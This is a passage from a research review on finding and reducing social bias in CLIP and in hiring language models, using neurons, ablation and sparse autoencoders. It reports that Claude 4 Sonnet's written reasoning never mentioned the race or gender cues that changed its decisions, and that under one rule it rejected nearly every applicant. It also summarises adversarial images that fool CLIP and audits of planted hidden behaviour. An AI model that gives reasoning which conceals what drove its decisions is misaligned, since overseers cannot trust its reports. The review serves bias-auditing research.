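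The two studies show that general lists of stereotypes and unpleasant words are enough to find the links to terrorism and illegal immigration. Both appeared after OpenAI's report on neurons, however, so they do not show that testers would have found these links first. Neither study tested RN50-x4, the version whose neurons Goh and colleagues examined. For OpenAI's CLIP, both used ViT-B/32, which has a different kind of image network. The neurons and the biased outputs were therefore found in related models, which is weaker evidence than finding both in one model.

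### Counting people in the training data

Auditors who have the training data can also look for bias there. Birhane and colleagues had only a neuron as evidence about OpenAI's private data, but *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) studied a public collection directly, using automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in its pictures. Two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately on race, about as well as they agreed with the classifier.

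The team then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with the whole dataset, the share of Middle Eastern people in these pictures was about three times as large, the share of Black people was 51% higher, the share of men was 57% higher, and the share of white people was 22% lower.

Girrbach and colleagues tested how far such patterns pass into a model. For each of more than two thousand words for social roles, they compared how often its pictures showed women with how strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M linked the word to women. In a linear fit, these counts accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender bias, depending on which photographs they used to probe it. Simple counts therefore predict much of the bias, though the data did not necessarily cause exactly that share of it. The results for race were inconclusive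 because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

The team also looked for themes linked to each group without specifying the themes in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on written descriptions of the people in the pictures rather than on CLIP's activations. For Middle Eastern men, the themes included Islam, weapons and the military. Researchers can therefore also discover unspecified associations by searching the data. Outsiders cannot search the data for OpenAI's CLIP, so examining neurons still has an advantage for that model.

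### Hiring decisions by language models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares the two approaches more directly, though in language models used for hiring. Earlier researchers had given such models applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias. Karvonen and Marks kept instructions of this kind but made the task more realistic by adding the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

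Adding information about Meta raised the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11%. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6% to 9% when they had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when they also had to select only the top 10%. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

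The results support both sides. A behavioural test found and measured the bias without looking inside the models. But the same models had passed the simpler tests, and small changes to the prompt made the bias appear and disappear. Karvonen and Marks think biases that get less attention than racial and gender bias probably also persist. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. The researchers looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the sign of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either one.

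They used the models' activations to reduce the bias. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as Black and white people, in a separate set of invented scenarios. After rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1. They then replaced each activation vector v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every applicant sits at the midpoint in that direction. Gaps usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, even when a candidate's college was the only clue to race. The cost was a loss of up to 3.7 percentage points on a general knowledge test. The method needs someone to name race or gender first, so it does not show that looking inside a model discovers bias.

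### Agents with and without access to activations

*Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), is a controlled test of whether reading a model's activations helps predict its behaviour. An AI agent saw a language model's response to a prompt and had to judge whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two misleading parameters in the program, it made the mistake in one of 30. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model that answers questions about activations, or a model that describes them in words.

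None of the tools helped. The researchers scored each agent by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen true prediction as more likely than a false one. For Gemma 3, access to the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across 1,294 predictions and several settings for each tool, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the written descriptions stated the link explicitly in only 0.6% of cases.

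That is a poor result for predicting behaviour, but OpenAI claimed only that neurons can suggest what to test. Karvonen and colleagues also took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, so the tools may have been less necessary than they seemed. However, someone had already noticed the behaviour in all four cases, whereas searching CLIP's neurons is appealing because nobody has to notice anything first. The researchers accept that tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for something unusual.

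They report that the same kinds of tools clearly helped in earlier experiments, where auditors looked for a behaviour that researchers had planted with narrow extra training. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, for example, an auditor may find that word active inside it even though it isn't in the prompt. Nobody planted CLIP's social biases, which came from ordinary captions, so there is less reason to expect them to stand out in this way. The negative result may not carry over to CLIP either, since it comes from language models and didn't test for social bias. None of these studies gave some auditors CLIP's neurons and others only its outputs, then compared the biases they found.

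## Whether a neuron's associations lead to biased behaviour

OpenAI's findings about CLIP's neurons could all be accurate and still not matter. A neuron that links the Middle East with terrorism harms nobody unless it changes which text CLIP matches to a picture or which pictures it returns for a search. An auditor who infers such behaviour from the neuron has to assume that its label is right and that the rest of the model uses it as the label suggests, and neither assumption is safe. An auditor also cannot safely declare the model fair after finding no offensive neuron, because CLIP may not keep its associations in single neurons.

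### What a neuron's label leaves out

Goh and colleagues at OpenAI judged about three quarters of their 50 sampled neurons interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). A label with one subject would be incomplete for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several. They noticed that these subjects often overlap superficially. One neuron responds to both actors and velociraptors, perhaps because the words are spelled similarly. Spelling may also explain why an angel neuron fires for California on a map, since it responds to the words "Los Angeles".

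The researchers had faced a similar question about a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cars and cats' heads. They concluded that it detects each separately, rather than something the two share, such as a likeness between headlights and eyes, because its feature visualizations contained a complete cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the metal and corners of a car. The same check on neuron 1257 could help show whether CLIP has learned to treat dark-skinned people and gorillas as visually similar.

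The team's labelled plots measure precision but not recall, so even an accurate label doesn't show how often a neuron responds to its subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 images strongly activate a terrorism neuron and 900 of them show the Middle East, a precision of 90%. If the collection has 100,000 pictures of the Middle East, the neuron responds strongly to only 0.9% of them, which is its recall. Recall is more useful than precision for predicting what CLIP will do with an ordinary photograph from Cairo.

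Labels are also based mostly on the images that activate a neuron most. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can predict a unit's responses from such images. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each of nine models, including two versions of CLIP, and showed each unit to 30 people. They tested 767 units in total and kept 76,000 answers that passed their quality checks.

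When the reference images were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model the units came from. Newer models, larger models and models with far more training data were no easier to understand than Inception v1, which was almost ten years old. In every model, feature visualizations helped people less than photographs did.

The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most extreme in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models, one of them a CLIP model, with images from the 99th percentile of activation. These images still activate the unit more than almost all others, but scores fell sharply, and close to chance with feature visualizations. Top images are therefore a poor guide even to fairly strong activations. For example, the Africa neuron responds mostly to ethnicity when it activates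 at medium strength.

This may be too pessimistic about the neurons that OpenAI studied. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were easier to understand than units in early ones, and the OpenAI team studied the last convolutional layer. The team could also see how each neuron responded to written words, which the participants could not. But the participants only had to match pictures, which is easier than naming what a unit detects.

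### What single neurons don't show

After the OpenAI team failed to find a San Francisco neuron, they calculated which neurons contribute to recognising the city. They had hoped to find a sensible combination, such as neurons for "California" and "city", but did not find one.

CLIP could also represent a prejudice across many neurons, so failing to find an offensive neuron does not show that the model is unbiased. Goh and colleagues likewise warned against inferring from the three Africa neurons that RN50-x4 cannot represent individual countries. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises.

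The opposite problem is that several neurons may do the same job, so removing one changes little. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They worked mainly on ViT-B/32, the OpenAI model that the studies of stereotyped words also tested. Its image encoder is a transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus one more vector that becomes the output. Each layer adds to these vectors. Within a layer, neurons process each vector separately, while attention heads move information between vectors.

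A neuron can add to the output vector directly, but in CLIP this direct contribution is almost the same for every image. Researchers can also replace the neuron's activation with its average and record how the output changes. Other neurons then tend to compensate, which hides what the neuron normally does. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the contribution that passes from the neuron through the later attention heads to the output. For an image I it is

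contribution(I) = Σₕ Σᵢ [pᵢ(I) × aₕᵢ(I)] × (P Vₕ w)

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and aₕᵢ is the weight head h gives to that position. The neuron adds the vector w when it fires, head h applies the matrix Vₕ to it, and P converts the result into the space images and texts share. The part in square brackets is a number that depends on the image, and the rest is a fixed vector for each head.

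The researchers compared the two methods on all the neurons of one late layer. When they replaced the activations with averages, ImageNet accuracy was still 52.3%, because the rest of the model compensated. When they replaced only the contributions through the heads, accuracy was 29.6%, so these neurons matter more than the first method indicated. But each neuron's contribution was significant for fewer than 2% of images, so a behavioural test with few relevant pictures could easily miss the effect of an offensive neuron.

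Each neuron's contributions point in roughly the same direction, which the researchers described as a sum of text vectors. Many of these descriptions mixed unrelated subjects. One included limousines, yachts, motorhomes and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

They then tested whether such overlaps could mislead CLIP. For example, to make it mistake dogs for deer, they took the 100 neurons that do most to separate the two labels and collected words from those neurons' descriptions. A language model wrote scenes that contained a dog and many of these words but no deer, and an image generator drew them. When CLIP had to choose between "dog" and "deer", it chose "deer" for 22.7% of the pictures on average. The rate was 0.3% when they used random neurons, and 3.3% when they chose words by their similarity to the labels, without using neurons. For four other pairs of labels, the method fooled CLIP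 with 5% to 8% of the pictures.

Accidental overlaps inside a model can therefore cause errors. Even if neuron 1257 turned out to be polysemantic and CLIP had learned no likeness between people and gorillas, the neuron could still contribute to an offensive label. But most of these success rates were low, even though the researchers filled the pictures with misleading objects and gave CLIP only two labels to choose from.

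### Holding an association and using it

Goh and colleagues accepted that a neuron for a sensitive subject does not necessarily make a model prejudiced. They suggested that CLIP's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help the model match hateful images with captions that refute them. A neuron that links Islam with terrorism might likewise help CLIP recognise a news report about prejudice against Muslims. They still considered such neurons "a warning sign for a wide range of possible biases".

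To find out whether a model uses an association, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the output changes. The OpenAI team did this for emotion words by raising neurons' activations on a blank image. Another method is ablation, which removes or neutralizes one part of a network. Goh and colleagues do not report ablating any of the three offensive neurons. With the public weights, someone could replace neuron 1257's activation with its average and repeat the FairFace test with added labels. If CLIP then gave Black people non-human labels less often, and ablating random neurons had no such effect, that would be good evidence that CLIP uses the association. If nothing changed, other neurons might have compensated.

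### Removing attention heads from CLIP

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on attention heads. They used a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, whose image encoder has 384 heads. The model sorted 25,416 photographs of people into 42 professions. For each profession, the researchers averaged each head's contribution over the photographs and compared the average with text vectors for the profession and for phrases such as "Woman", "Masculine face" and "Elderly". They selected heads that matched one gender or age group clearly more than the others.

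To measure bias, they used Cramér's V, which shows how strongly the model's labels depend on gender:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (N × (m − 1)))

O is the number of pictures of one gender that received a particular label, E is the number expected if gender made no difference, and N is the total number of pictures. The value m is the smaller of the number of groups and the number of labels, so m − 1 is 1 when there are two genders. If CLIP labels 60 of 100 pictures of male doctors and 40 of 100 pictures of female doctors "doctor", and the rest "nurse", every E is 50, χ² is 8, and V is √(8/200), or 0.2. V is 0 if men and women receive each label at the same rate, and 1 if each label goes to only one gender.

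The researchers selected four heads for gender and replaced each one's contribution with its average over all the photographs. Overall V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. In ten trials with four random heads from the same layers, V stayed at 0.381 on average.

This overall change is small, and the method of selecting heads may exaggerate it. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for choosing heads, kept the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy, and reported the final result on the same photographs. They did not choose the random heads this way. Still, the reduction in V was more than nine times the standard deviation among the random sets, so selection alone probably doesn't explain it. The overall V is also hard to interpret. It cannot be an average over the professions, because only two of them score above 0.3.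 If it pools all the photographs, even a perfect classifier would score above zero whenever the men and women in them have different jobs.

The results for doctors are clearer.

| Photographs of doctors | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Women labelled "doctor" | 13.4% | 29.6% |
| Women labelled "nurse" | 78.2% | 55.3% |
| Men labelled "doctor" | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Men labelled "nurse" | 39.4% | 36.7% |

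One head in the final layer accounted for 87% of the fall in V for doctors. This is good evidence that the model was using gender information to choose between "doctor" and "nurse". Accuracy on photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points after the ablation, so the model was also using that information to get some answers right. Of the 19 professions with a significant gender difference, accuracy rose in 11, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The researchers therefore recommend ablation for diagnosis but not repair.

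The method failed for age, where ablating the three selected heads reduced the overall V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age difference was among guards. The model correctly labelled 89.3% of photographs of young guards but only 44.8% of those of older guards. Ablation did not improve accuracy for the older guards, though there were only 29 of them. Age bias may be spread over many parts of the model, or the method may be bad at finding it.

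### Switching off units of a sparse autoencoder

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, tried to reduce bias by switching off units of a sparse autoencoder attached to the last layer of CLIP's image side, its text side or both. They trained the autoencoder on faces or captions without labels for gender, age or race, then used such labels to choose units. A unit qualified if it was active for at least 90% of the examples from one group and less than 90% in every other group. For each group, they set the qualifying unit with the highest average activation to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilt CLIP's vector, and they usually mixed 60% of the rebuilt vector with 40% of the original.

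They searched the faces in FairFace with neutral descriptions, such as "A photo of a CEO", and measured gender bias in the top 1,000 results with Max Skew:

Max Skew = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(group's share of the results / its expected share)

With two genders, the expected share of each is half. If 70% of the results are men, Max Skew is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. An and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, so this result would score 34 and equal shares would score 0. The table compares their method with others that adjust CLIP's queries or vectors without identifying units inside it.

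| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Learned prefix added to each query | 11.9 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.7 |
| SANER, which removes gender from neutral queries | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | Not reported |
| Bend-VLM, which adjusts each query separately | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Autoencoder on the image side | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
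| Autoencoder on the text side | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |

On the text side, the autoencoder gave the best results for adjectives and stereotypes, but SANER and Bend-VLM did better for occupations and activities, so looking inside CLIP was competitive but not clearly better. For occupations, the text-side autoencoder reduced the score from the equivalent of a 70–30 split between the genders to about 59–41.

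A further test casts doubt on the explanation for the image side. Switching off the gender units gave a gender score of 13.9, but switching off random units gave 14.1, so almost all of the improvement must have come from passing the vectors through the autoencoder rather than from the units the researchers had identified. The chosen units did matter for age (83.2, against 95.8 for random units) and race (55.8, against 61.0). Yasser and colleagues, by contrast, could locate gender bias but not age bias. The two teams used different versions of CLIP and different methods, so it is probably not true of CLIP in general that gender bias is easy to locate or that age bias is hard to locate.

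An and colleagues also provide an example of a model that retains information but uses it less. After their usual change to the image side, search results were more balanced, but a classifier could still tell a person's gender from CLIP's vectors 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% before. Using only the rebuilt vector reduced the bias further but lowered accuracy on ten easy ImageNet categories from 99.5% to 59.1%, whereas the usual mixture kept it at 97.5%.

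In both 2026 studies, the researchers named the attributes in advance. Yasser and colleagues wrote phrases for gender and age, and An and colleagues chose units using demographic labels. Their results show that researchers can sometimes locate a known bias inside CLIP and reduce it, but not that inspecting every head or unit would reveal a bias nobody had suspected.

Setting units to zero can also make bias worse, as Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a classifier to predict gender from an autoencoder's units, took the 16 units it relied on most and removed their contribution from CLIP's image vectors. Max Skew fell from 33 to 22 on FairFace but rose from 29 to 57 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, although the CelebA results varied widely between runs. CLIP's score for recognising hair colour in the group for which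 it did worst also fell, from 0.755 to 0.521, where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers attribute this to the units representing more than gender. One represents something like "human and male" and another "human and female", so removing them also removes information about people in general, including their hair. The result also depends on how the units are chosen. When the researchers chose them by how closely they followed CLIP's own match with phrases such as "a photo of a male", zeroing them reduced Max Skew on CelebA to 24 and left the hair-colour score at 0.748.

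Bărbălau and colleagues proposed subtracting one gender's units from the other's, so that what they have in common cancels out. They then remove the resulting female-to-male direction from each image vector. With a third way of choosing units, Max Skew on CelebA fell to 26 and the hair-colour score stayed at 0.752. The method still needs photographs labelled by gender, and it currently works only for attributes with two values, so it could not remove an association with race or religion.
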